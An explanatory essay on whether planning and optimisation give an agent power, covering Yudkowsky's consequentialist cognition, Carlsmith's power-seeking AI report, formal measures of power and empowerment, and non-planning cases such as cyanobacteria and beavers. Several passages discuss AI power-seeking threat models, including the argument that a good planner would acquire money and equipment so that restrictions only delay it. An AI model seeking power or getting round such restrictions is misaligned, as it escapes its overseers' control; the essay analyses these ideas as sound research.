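# Planning and optimisation as the source of an agent's power over its environment

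## What is the claim that planning makes an agent powerful?

Planning means choosing actions by using a model to predict their results and comparing those predictions. Many arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that this ability gives an agent power over its surroundings. For example, people predict what a dam would do to a river, work out how to build one, and gain some control over the water. On this view, a machine that could predict more and work things out better would gain more control. Forecasters rely on this idea when they estimate how much influence future AI systems could gain, but it combines several claims that need different evidence.

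### The vocabulary, in one taxi ride

Most of the terms can be explained with a taxi ride, a running example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. An agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A human driver senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands and feet, while an automated taxi has cameras and controls the steering and brakes. The environment is whatever the agent acts in, which here includes the roads, traffic, pedestrians and passenger. The goal describes the situation the agent should bring about, such as the passenger standing at the airport.

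A policy is a rule that maps situations, and sometimes goals, to actions. "If the car in front brakes, brake" is a small part of one. A taxi could in principle make the whole trip on such rules, but Russell and Norvig point out that the rules for when to turn and when to go straight work for only one destination, and that somebody must replace them all to send the taxi anywhere else.

A driver with a world model can do without that rewriting. A world model is an internal representation that predicts how the environment changes after each action, for example that taking this turning leads to the ring road, or that braking on wet tarmac takes a longer distance. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, from the agent, which uses the model and selects actions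 in the light of a task. They also distinguish predicting one step, which is enough for braking, from simulating many, which a route requires. In a simulation, each prediction starts from the state where the last one ended.

Search means generating and comparing possible actions, or sequences of actions, before acting. A driver who considers three routes and picks one has searched. The driver has also planned, because they used a world model to predict the result of each route.

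Optimisation is a wider term than planning. It covers any process that reliably brings about states from a small target set, whether or not the process plans. For example, a taxi firm could let its drivers wander, time every trip, and each month keep only the routes that reached the airport fastest. After some years its taxis would take excellent routes, even though nobody at the firm had predicted which routes would be fast. Natural selection optimises in roughly the same way, without foresight.

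An agent's power over its environment is its ability to bring about a wide range of chosen outcomes. A taxi that hits a gas main may change the neighbourhood more than a thousand ordinary trips would, but this doesn't make the taxi more powerful, because nobody could have used the crash to get a different result.

### From forecast to action

The most direct statement of the claim is Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an unsigned entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Its probable author is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Consequentialist cognition means selecting actions because of their predicted results and has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name. It has three steps:

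1. Forecast the results of the available options.
2. Rank those results by preference.
3. Output the action whose forecast result ranks highest.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine whose only aim is more paperclips. Anyone who predicts that it would improve its own abilities if it could is assuming four things: the machine can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, it forecasts more paperclips if it improves itself, it ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, and it acts on that ranking. A machine with the same preference but no ability to forecast would not choose to improve itself. Any prediction of the form "it prefers Y, so it will do X" is therefore partly a claim about cognitive ability.

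Ranking is not quite enough when the forecasts are uncertain, as the Arbital entry notes in passing. Say the motorway takes 25 minutes on four days out of five and 70 minutes on the fifth, while the back roads always take 35. Everyone agrees that 25 beats 35 and 35 beats 70, and the driver still does not know which way to go. The driver needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and can then weight the numbers by probability:

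expected utility of an action = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway scores −34 and the back roads −35, so the motorway is slightly better. If the passenger will miss a flight when the trip takes over 40 minutes, utility might instead be 1 for catching the flight and 0 for missing it. The back roads then score 1 and the motorway 0.8, so the back roads are the better choice even though the forecasts are the same.

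Retargetability is much of the reason for thinking that planners are powerful, because a planner stays effective when its goal changes and the rest of the system stays the same. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on the division between prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that good predictors tend to converge because they check their forecasts against the same reality, while good steerers may aim for different outcomes, as two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do.

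### Working backwards, and across domains

When a planner looks forward from every option, the number of sequences to consider grows quickly. If a taxi can turn left, turn right or go straight on at each of twenty junctions, there are 3^20 sequences of turns, or about 3.5 billion. Backward chaining is one way to reduce the search. The planner starts from the desired outcome, finds events that would bring it about, then finds events that would bring those about, and continues until it reaches something it can do now. Suppose a passenger must be at the airport by noon, and the airport is across a river with one bridge, which closes at eleven. The taxi must cross before eleven, so it should leave at once. The method helps most when few events lead to the goal, as with the single bridge. On an open grid of streets, there may be as many ways back from the destination as there are ways forward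 from the start.

Chess programs that search far ahead are consequentialists over a narrow domain. They choose moves by predicting replies and counter-replies, but they predict only what happens on the board. Yudkowsky considers people distinctive because they follow chains of events from one domain into another. In the Arbital entry's example, a person makes a chess move that wins a game, wins a tournament as a result, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket to buy milk. No single specialist model covers that chain, so a planner has to know something about chess, prizes, car hire and shops, and use the output of one model as the input to the next. Yudkowsky writes that an AI that could learn many domains and plan across them would begin to be a consequentialist about the real world.

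He argues that humans are dangerous only because they can imagine a future and plan a way there, or imagine a result and engineer a technology that delivers it. He concludes that most of an AI's impact would likewise come from its being a good enough consequentialist "or solving the same cognitive problems that consequentialists solve".

That last clause weakens the claim a good deal. Yudkowsky uses the word "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that behave as if they were aiming at a future without forecasting it. A program that has learned the video game Pong may simply repeat whatever won last time, and a rat in a familiar maze may do the same. This works until the environment changes. Behaviour selected by past results is still fitted to the old environment, whereas a planner can update its model and choose again. The Pong program is a possible counterexample if the claim is about explicit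 forecasting. But if the claim also covers anything that solves the same problems by other means, it includes the Pong program, and it is hard to say what could count against it.

Yudkowsky and Soares run a similar risk in their book when they define intelligence as predicting and steering, whatever mechanism does it. They have good reason to leave the mechanism open, since the stock market predicts prices without resembling a brain. But it is true by definition that systems that are good at steering the world can steer it. The interesting question is whether they do so by modelling and comparing outcomes.

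### Carlsmith's picture

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more guarded version as the backdrop to a longer argument about humans losing control of AI systems. Carlsmith claims that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world, and that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. The evidence for the first claim is the scale and sophistication of what people have deliberately made, such as the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator near Geneva) and the Bingham Canyon Mine (an enormous open-pit copper mine in Utah).

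The claim is specifically about intentional control, since many things, such as glaciers, transform landscapes without intending to. The collider is different because people specified in advance what it should do and then arranged matter until it did that. It is probably the best of the three examples for anyone who thinks planning is the source of power, because nobody could have reached a working collider by trying arrangements of magnets and keeping the ones that worked. Tokyo supports the claim less clearly, because although officials planned parts of it, millions of residents, builders and firms were pursuing their own ends, and nobody compared the finished city with the alternatives and chose it.

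Carlsmith attributes human power to "intelligence", his shorthand for a cluster of nine abilities: people can plan, learn, communicate, deduce, remember, explain, imagine, experiment and cooperate in ways other species cannot. People also exercise these abilities collectively, using a largely inherited culture and technology. Carlsmith declines to define intelligence as "optimization power" or "achieving objectives", which keeps his claim from being true by definition but also makes it less specific than Yudkowsky's. Tokyo and the collider are evidence for the whole cluster, so someone who believes that human power comes mostly from cooperation or accumulated knowledge can accept every one of his examples.

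In a footnote, he grants that the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology. He also lists the roles of culture, technology and economic exchange among the ways his picture could mislead. He finds the popular comparison of humans with chimpanzees suggestive but far from conclusive.

Planning is central to agency, the other half of "intelligent agency". Carlsmith defines an agentic planner as a system that has objectives, uses models of the world to plan how to reach them, and carries out the plans. He sets no requirements for the algorithm inside the system, as long as the system fits this description closely enough that people can predict its behaviour by assuming the description is true. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies, but thermostats and forest fires do not. In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that a system can be able to plan without being driven by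 a plan. For example, a language model might be capable of some planning while its output comes from some other process.

### Three claims that sound like one

"Planning makes agents powerful" can mean that planning is necessary for great power, that it is sufficient for great power, or that differences in planning explain differences in power. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a taxi driver must be able to steer, but steering ability alone is not enough to earn a living, and it probably explains little of why some drivers earn more than others.

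One good counterexample would refute the claim that planning is necessary for power. It would have to be something that reaches many different goals, in situations it has not met before, with no model and no search inside it. A hurricane does not qualify, however much it destroys, because nobody can choose the result. Even with a system that met these conditions, people could still disagree about where the planning took place. *When to Plan* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent can either react at once or stop and plan. The reactive part does not look ahead when it runs, but it learned its behaviour by imitating a planner's recorded choices. Someone defending the claim can reasonably reply that the planning happened earlier, but they then have to say whether planning by a system's teachers or designers always counts. If it does, very little that people build could be a counterexample.

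The claim that planning is sufficient to make an agent powerful looks weaker. Stockfish, a chess program, plays chess better than any human, but as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, it can still be stopped by turning it off, which anyone near the switch can do. Defenders of the claim can reply that Stockfish plans only about chess, while the claim concerns planning across domains. But people who plan well across domains and have little power are not rare, and some of them are in prison. Planning selects among the options an agent has, and an agent with no money, tools or allies may have only poor ones. Defenders answer that a good enough planner would plan to acquire these resources. The disagreement is therefore about how much power an agent can gain from a weak starting position by thinking well, and the useful evidence would be cases in which good planners began with almost nothing.

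A planner also needs an accurate model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, reports that if a world model is not grounded in the environment's real rules, its predictions become less accurate the more steps ahead it predicts. A long plan made with such a model can be worse than a short one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different argument against the sufficiency claim. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they separate "intelligence" into capability and power. They predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations even when AI is advanced. The distinction does not prove that prediction, but it does show that the sufficiency claim needs to explain how capability turns into power when other people hold the resources and want to keep them.

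To test the claim about differences, a researcher would ideally change how well an agent plans, hold its model, tools and opponents fixed, and measure how much more it achieves. *When to Plan* comes close to this, since its agent receives an accurate world model and the experiment varies only when and how deeply it plans. In the main setting, each planning step takes 50% more time than a reactive one. If planning took no extra time, the best strategy would be to plan always, but if it took long enough, reacting would be better in all but the most unfamiliar situations. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how long planning takes and how new the situation is. Comparisons between people, states or species are much harder to interpret, because better planners usually also differ in learning, communication and inherited tools.

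Forecasters care because each claim supports a different prediction. Carlsmith's report put the chance of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10%. Such estimates rest partly on the idea that agents that plan well can get and keep power. If planning is necessary for that, AI systems that do not plan have limited power, and the question is whether developers can build useful ones. The Arbital entry expresses doubt, noting that many proposals for using "oracles", systems that only answer questions, involve asking for plans that people then carry out.

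If planning is sufficient for power, restricting an AI's money, network access or equipment only delays its gaining power, because a good planner will find a way to get those resources. Such restrictions could matter more than the quality of the planning if planning is not sufficient. If differences in planning explain differences in power, a forecaster can use measured progress in planning to predict growth in power, but only after finding out how much power a given improvement adds and whether the next improvement of the same size adds as much.

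## How can an agent's power over its environment be measured?

To find out how much power better planning adds, a researcher needs a measure of power that does not mention planning. Otherwise, better planning could count as more power by definition. Several such measures exist, but they give different results about which agents are powerful, partly because some score what an agent achieved and others score what it could have achieved.

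### Bits of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting outcomes. List everything that could have happened, rank it by the agent's preferences, and find the share that is at least as good as what did happen. A small share means that the agent hit a small target. A base-2 logarithm turns the share into bits:

optimisation power = −log2(number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ number of possible outcomes)

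Suppose a taxi passenger wants to reach one of a city's 1,024 blocks and ranks the others by how far they would have to walk from there. A taxi that stops at the right block has achieved the best of 1,024 outcomes, which scores 10 bits because 2^10 = 1,024. If it stops at one of the four neighbouring blocks, which tie for second place, five outcomes are at least as good as the one it reached, so it scores log2(1,024 ÷ 5), or about 7.7 bits. Each halving of the number of outcomes at least as good as the result adds one bit. *How to measure optimisation power*, an online post about the idea, gives the example of a one-in-a-million result, which scores 19.9 bits, and then asks what a million random tries would be.

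The score can depend on which list of possible outcomes someone chooses before counting them. If the map shows only 32 districts, a taxi that reaches the right one scores 5 bits. If the map divides every block into four sides, for a total of 4,096, and the passenger cares which side they get out on, the same trip scores 12 bits. Detail that the passenger does not care about makes no difference, since four acceptable sides out of 4,096 is 10 bits, the same as one block out of 1,024.

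The measure also depends on the choice of baseline, meaning how likely each outcome would be without the agent's efforts. Plain counting treats all blocks as equally likely. If empty taxis instead end up at the airport half the time because there is a taxi rank there, reaching the airport scores only one bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents the baseline as a default probability distribution, which can describe what happens either if nobody acts or after some default action. If the default is a parked taxi with no driver, the probability of reaching the airport is zero, so the score for getting there is infinite.

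Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems and offers the measure as a standard to aim at. Even an exact score describes one outcome that has already happened, so a lottery winner gets a high score for buying one ticket. When a plan's consequences are known or can be measured repeatedly, Yudkowsky proposes removing the luck by comparing the plan's expected utility with that of other possible plans. A taxi with jammed steering that always ends up at the airport is a harder case. If the baseline treats all destinations as equally likely, the taxi scores 10 bits whenever a passenger wants the airport, yet it gives nobody much power because it can't go anywhere else.

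One of the first commenters on the post objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. This is a problem if the score is meant to measure intelligence, and Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. For a measure of power, it is closer to an advantage, since money does help people get what they want. But it also means that a high score is no evidence of planning. Another commenter compared an agent that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many hills. The second task seems harder, but if the two landscapes are the same size, both agents get the same number of bits. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring the result rather than the effort, which depends on who is searching.

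### A ball in a valley

Daniel Filan has pointed out that some definitions of optimisation would make a bottle cap an optimiser, because it keeps water molecules inside a bottle, and far fewer arrangements have all the water inside than have some of it outside. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, avoids this by looking at how a system changes over time instead of how improbable its final state is.

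An optimising system, in Flint's sense, tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. A ball in a valley is the simplest case. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target set is the bottom. The ball still ends up at the bottom if somebody pushes it while it is rolling, but not if somebody turns it into a cube. The bottle cap is not an optimising system because its target set is as large as its basin, and because a water molecule moved outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

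Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom leaves the target set and the basin unchanged. But a barrier halfway down the slope would stop a ball rolling on its own, whereas a reasonably clever robot would lift the ball over it. The system with the robot recovers from more kinds of disturbance, so it is more robust. It is also fragile in new ways, since cutting a wire or flipping one critical bit in the robot's memory can disable the robot, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

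The robot also makes the system dualistic, meaning that an observer can distinguish the part that does the optimising (the robot) from the part it works on (the ball). A tree has no such division. It grows back after losing a branch, or even after being cut off at the base of the trunk, but Flint argues that it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree is doing the optimising. The DNA is a poor candidate because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and natural selection explains how the tree came to exist but not what drives this particular tree upwards.

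The property closest to power is retargetability. Reversing a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley just as well. No microscopic change to the ball and the valley would have the same effect. The tree is less retargetable than the robot but more so than the ball and the valley, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean editing the DNA in all of its cells at once. The robot's power may not belong to the robot, since whoever can edit its memory can choose where the ball goes.

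Flint's definition is useful here because it includes systems that do not plan, so researchers can compare them with systems that do. It does not provide a number, because robustness covers both how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be, and there is no common scale for comparing a two-metre shove with a flipped bit. The definition also fits some optimisers badly. For example, a program that finds the lowest point of a curve with one line of algebra has no path to the answer that anyone could disturb. A program that finds the same point by repeatedly stepping downhill meets the definition easily, because it will still reach that point if someone overwrites its current guess while it runs.

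### Counting an agent's options

Empowerment does supply a number, and it concerns what an agent could do. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, borrowed the idea from the theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions as messages and its later sensor readings as what arrives at the other end. A channel's capacity is the largest amount of information that can get through it when the sender chooses messages in the best possible way, and an agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its next n actions to its sensors n steps later:

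empowerment = maximum, over all ways of choosing the actions, of I(actions; later sensor state)

The I stands for mutual information, which is how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent has a hundred actions and they all lead to the same reading, the reading carries no information about the action, and the agent's empowerment is zero. If it can reliably produce either of two readings, its empowerment is one bit. Noise lowers empowerment because it makes actions harder to tell apart by their results. *Empowerment*, an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that when there is no noise and every sequence of actions has exactly one result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

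An agent on a square grid that can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put, has 5^3 = 125 possible three-step sequences, but many of them end in the same cell. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives the number of cells reachable in n steps on an open grid as 2n² + 2n + 1, which is 25 for three steps. If the agent can sense its own position, its empowerment is log2 25, or 4.64 bits. If moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, an agent starting in a corner can reach only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 cells, at distances of zero to three, and its empowerment is log2 10, or 3.32 bits.

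These figures depend on the grid, the sensors and the available moves, not on how the agent behaves. The formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never use. A careful planner and an agent that moves at random therefore have the same empowerment when they stand on the same cell. Planning can still affect empowerment over time, because a planner can avoid the corners that a random walker will sometimes enter. To study planning with empowerment, a researcher would have to track where the agents end up, not just score them at the start.

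The measure depends heavily on the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid and gave the agent five steps. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which is 5.93 bits. When it can push the box and sense where it is, the figure rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, or about 221 combinations of agent position and box position. When it can push the box but not sense it, the figure is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. Klyubin and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that the measure would depend only on what the agent itself can perceive and do. This is strange for a measure of power over the world, because an agent may change a good deal without perceiving the result, as when someone posts a letter and never hears what became of it.

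Empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. With one step, an agent in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field, unless it is next to a wall. With a hundred steps in a ten-by-ten maze, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log2 100 and the measure no longer distinguishes good positions from bad ones. Plain empowerment also counts sequences of actions that the agent lacks the resources to carry out. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) restricts the count to sequences that fit within the agent's initial budget. On the open grid, an agent with three steps but fuel for only one move could reach 5 cells instead of 25, giving it an empowerment of 2.32 bits. This version is probably better for comparing agents with different budgets.

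### Reaching the goals an agent might have

Having many options is worth little if the agent wants none of them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs an extreme case. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it, and a robot assistant decides which controls will respond. In one arrangement, the person can flip any one of seven switches at each step, or none, but the switches have nothing to do with the goals and every control that leads to a goal is blocked. Eight options at each step give 8^3 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other arrangement, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never reach one, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant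 that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first arrangement, in which the person cannot reach their goal.

The alternative is to measure how reliably an agent would reach each of its possible goals. Jobst Heitzig and a co-author proposed such a measure, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build on it. For every goal on a list, somebody estimates the probability that the agent would reach it if it tried, and then combines the estimates:

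power = log2(sum over the goals of (probability of reaching the goal)^ζ)

The exponent ζ controls how much reliability counts. When ζ is 1, an agent that is certain to reach either of two goals has one bit of power, and so does an agent that has a 50% chance of reaching each of four. When ζ is 2, the first agent still has one bit, but the second has zero. The original measure requires ζ to be above 1, so that reliable success counts for more, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow 1.

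This measure distinguishes the planner from the random walker, whereas empowerment gives both 4.64 bits. Suppose each goal is to be on a particular one of the 25 cells on the open grid after three steps, and the exponent is 1. A planner with an accurate map reaches any goal with probability 1, so its probabilities add up to 25 and its power is log2 25, or 4.64 bits. A random walker moves the same way whatever its goal, so its probabilities of reaching the 25 cells add up to 1 and its power is log2 1, or zero.

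*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives a definition that falls between empowerment and this measure. It represents goals as reward functions and defines the power of a state, roughly, as how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, over a distribution of goals. In a simplified version with a three-step deadline and a target drawn evenly from the cells of a ten-by-ten grid, an agent near the middle could reach 25 of the 100 possible targets, for a power of 0.25, and an agent in a corner could reach 10, for a power of 0.10. If the target is always that corner cell, the order is reversed. The definition therefore depends on goals, unlike empowerment. But it assumes an optimal agent, so, as with empowerment, a better planner gets no higher score than a worse one in the same state.

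To test whether planning adds power, a researcher needs a score that depends on how the agent actually chooses. Optimisation power meets this requirement for one goal at a time, and the probability-based measure meets it for a whole list of goals. However, somebody has to choose the goals on the list, and an agent could look powerful or helpless depending on that choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that people care whether a room is clean and not where each speck of dust lies, but no formula can determine which goals are worth including.

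The choice between measures matters in ordinary cases as well as contrived ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, without useless switches or other tricks. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the chance of reaching goals. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean an identical order. The two kinds of score are related because an agent that can reliably reach many separate goals must have at least some ability to influence what happens. But an agent can have that influence without being able to reliably reach many separate goals, as the seven switches show.

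### Telling whether a system has a goal

Several of these measures assume that the observer knows what the agent wants, so an observer can cheat by choosing the goal after seeing the outcome. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string of heads and tails, anyone can claim afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that string and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to attribute a goal only if doing so saves more information in predicting what happens next than it takes to describe what the mind wants and how powerful it is. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough to predict every flip, and adding that the coin wants to do so saves nothing.

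A commenter on the same post pointed out that an observer must also consider how probable a result would be with an optimiser, not only how probable it would be without one. Suppose any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though a result that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it chooses at random. For example, a taxi might reach a fork where the airport is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If the taxi always takes the correct road, supposing that its goal is to reach the airport improves the prediction by one bit. If it takes the correct road 80% of the time, the improvement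 is about 0.28 bits, and if it does so half the time, there is no improvement. The measure needs only the system's behaviour and a model of its situation, so it doesn't show whether the system carries out any search internally.

How clearly a system pursues a goal is also a poor measure of its power, because the system may never achieve the goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this precise with "goal revelation", which is how much a watcher who sees everything that happens could learn about which goal the agent had. In one example, a person has one of two goals, and the controls deliver the chosen one 90% of the time and otherwise do nothing informative. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody then swaps the controls, so that trying for either goal delivers the other, the person never gets what they want, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because a watcher who knows about the swap can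 work out the goal just as often. Goal revelation is also limited by how many kinds of behaviour the goals lead to. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching can reveal at most one bit about the goal.

Forecasters should keep the two kinds of score separate. Evidence that an AI system pursues goals more consistently than its predecessor bears on how to predict its behaviour, but whether it reaches those goals more often depends on its tools, its opponents and the quality of its choices.

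### The work or the engine

None of these measures requires examining the system's internal workings. In 2021, commenters disputed this point in response to a published dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which was mainly about whether very capable AI has to be dangerous. Yudkowsky had talked about systems that steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes. One commenter was puzzled about whose possibilities such a system narrows, since the world goes only one way and possibilities exist only in somebody's model of it.

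The commenter suggested that the possibilities might be either the observer's or the system's own. An "outcome pump", in the commenter's terms, is a system that gets a remarkably good result relative to what we think could have happened. A "consequentialist" is a system that considers several futures and picks one. A competent consequentialist is an outcome pump more or less by definition. The substantial claim is the converse, that only a consequentialist can be a powerful outcome pump. This seems to need some restriction, because fires and black holes also push their surroundings towards predictable results. The commenter suggested that requiring robustness or retargetability might rule them out.

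Yudkowsky replied that the commenter should forget about consequentialists, as the commenter had defined them, and talk only about powerful outcome pumps until much later in the discussion. He wanted people to "understand the work before understanding the engines", because nearly all the important ideas follow from the kind of work, not the kind of engine doing it. He allowed that when somebody points to a particular human who did such work without the expected side effects, one has to look at that human engine and its circumstances. The commenter still doubted this order, suspecting that physicists' idea of work may itself have grown out of a lot of thinking about actual engines.

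Yudkowsky's order is the right one for measurement because it keeps planning out of the definition of power. But the claim that planning makes agents powerful is about how they achieve results, so measuring the results cannot settle it. Ramana Kumar takes a similar position on AI models in *All of Ramana Kumar's Comments + Replies*. If a model can robustly achieve things, he does not care how, but he adds that it may be impossible to do so without being built like an optimiser, and that nobody has resolved this.

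On the grid, a researcher could give one agent a map to plan with and another a table that lists the correct moves for each of the 25 destinations. Both would reach every goal, so they would score the same on every measure of their results. The researcher could then add a wall that blocks some of the routes but leaves every cell within three steps. The planner could add the wall to its map, but some entries in the table would fail. Repeating this with many different walls, and counting the goals each agent still reaches, would measure how much of their power comes from planning and how much comes from the table.

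## Can an environment be reshaped without planning?

Planning is not necessary for a large effect on an environment, since bacteria changed the composition of the atmosphere. It is harder to say whether planning is necessary for power, because power means being able to bring about a range of chosen outcomes. Bacteria, beavers, termites and evolution can each do some of what a planner does, so comparing them helps to show what planning adds.

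### Oxygen as waste

Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to split water, which releases oxygen. West (2022), in *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen*, describes this oxygen as an unwanted by-product that the cells had to discard to thrive. Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue (2015), in *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event*, attribute the first lasting rise of oxygen in the air to these bacteria. According to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, oxygen increased at least ten-thousandfold about 2.45 billion years ago, from one part per million or less to probably about 1% of the atmosphere. It was toxic to many microbes of the time. It also removed methane, a greenhouse gas, and so probably contributed to ice ages in which glaciers came close to the Equator.

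Signs of oxygen go back as far as 2.9 billion years, so cyanobacteria had probably been releasing it for hundreds of millions of years before it built up. *Diurnal Fe(II)/Fe(III) cycling and enhanced O2 production* lists several possible reasons for the delay. For example, sulphur and other substances may have used up the oxygen, or the bacteria may have needed time to adapt to open water. *Spermatophyta Molecular Clock* dates the rise in oxygen to between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago, so it may have lasted 300 million years.

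The bacteria that oxygenated the atmosphere had an enormous effect on it but no power over it. Each cell released oxygen regardless of what happened to the air, and nobody could have used the cells to produce a different atmosphere. Anyone who said the bacteria were aiming for an oxygen-rich planet would be choosing the goal after seeing the outcome.

### Ecosystem engineers

Ecologists have a name for organisms that change their surroundings physically. Jones, Lawton and Shachak (1994), in *Organisms as ecosystem engineers*, define an ecosystem engineer as an organism that alters the supply of resources to other species by changing the physical state of materials. A beaver does this by turning living trees into a dam, and a tree does it with its own body, by shading the ground and slowing the wind. (Releasing oxygen would be chemical engineering, which they mention but leave aside.)

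Jones and colleagues list six factors that determine how large an engineer's impact is, and foresight is not among them: how much each individual does in its lifetime, how densely the population lives, how widely it is spread, how long it has been there, how long its constructions last, and how many resources and other species they affect. On some tropical coasts, bacteria bore into the cliffs and small molluscs scrape away the rock to eat them, which apparently speeds up erosion at least tenfold. Edible crabs off western Scotland dig conspicuous pits in the sea bed, but researchers who kept them out of some areas for a year found no landscape-level difference, probably because there were too few crabs.

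Organisms can reshape their environment in ways that help them, but they can also do it by accident. The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that a beaver's pond lets it travel by water, which is safer than walking and makes it easier to move wood. Natural selection can therefore favour building dams. A hoofprint that fills with rainwater may also become a habitat, but it does nothing for the animal that left it. Although this difference hardly matters to the insects living in the water, it matters for the question of power because only the dam is the product of optimisation.

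According to the theory of niche construction, which John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed, organisms also change the selection pressures on themselves and their descendants. A young beaver inherits its parents' genes and often their pond, and over many generations life in ponds favours beavers that swim well. Animals and their surroundings can come to suit each other this way without any animal intending it.

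### How selection imitates foresight

Suppose spiders differ in the webs they weave and their offspring inherit the differences. Spiders whose webs catch more flies have more young, so more spiders in the next generation weave such webs. New variations appear, and the process repeats. After enough generations, the webs look as though an engineer had designed them to catch flies. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky accepts, as an approximation, the everyday explanation that spiders weave webs to catch food. Strictly, though, spiders weave them because similar webs caught prey in the past.

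The approximation fails when the future stops resembling the past. Yudkowsky's example is birth control. Human desires evolved when sex often led to children, so a desire for sex was enough to spread a person's genes. Contraception breaks that connection without removing the desire. Selection could favour people who want children for their own sake, but this would take many generations, whereas a couple who understand what contraception does can stop using it the day they decide to have a child.

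A reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, can have the same weakness. In the video game Pong, the player moves a paddle to return a ball. The learner starts with roughly random moves, and each time it wins a point, training makes the moves that led up to it more likely. Eventually the paddle is usually in the right place when the ball arrives, even if nothing in the program predicts where the ball will go. If somebody then reversed the controls, the learner would move the paddle the wrong way until it had lost enough points for training to change its behaviour.

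The learner needs games where evolution needs generations, so it adapts much faster. But both have to fail for a while before they change.

### Beavers and the sound of water

Beaver dams look like deliberate attempts to make ponds. In the 1960s, the Swedish biologist Lars Wilsson tested how much beavers need to know to build a dam. According to Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver*, he raised young beavers apart from their parents and then released them into running water, where they built dams using the same techniques as their parents. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*, which retells the Gizmodo article, adds that these first attempts were nearly perfect. The beavers did not build in still or silent water.

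Wilsson then played them a recording of running water, and they built over the loudspeaker. When he put the speaker inside a concrete wall, they piled mud and sticks against the wall. In another test, he let water drain out through a clear, silent pipe while the recording played somewhere else. The beavers covered the speaker and failed to stop the leak, although they could see it. An animal choosing its actions by their predicted effect on the water level should have ignored the speaker and blocked the pipe. People now use this weakness to prevent floods by running a quiet pipe through the dam, because beavers leave such pipes alone.

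But sound cannot be the whole explanation. Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, recorded 27 dams at 17 sites in two Polish lake districts to which beavers had returned. People could hear running water at only one of those sites before the beavers built there. Along one river, Żurowski found many places where water gurgled over branches and other obstacles, but beavers had not built dams there. Beavers may hear trickles that people can't, but this would not explain why they ignored the loud places. Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, separated the flow of water from its sound in a test of one young beaver, and the beaver avoided the sound.

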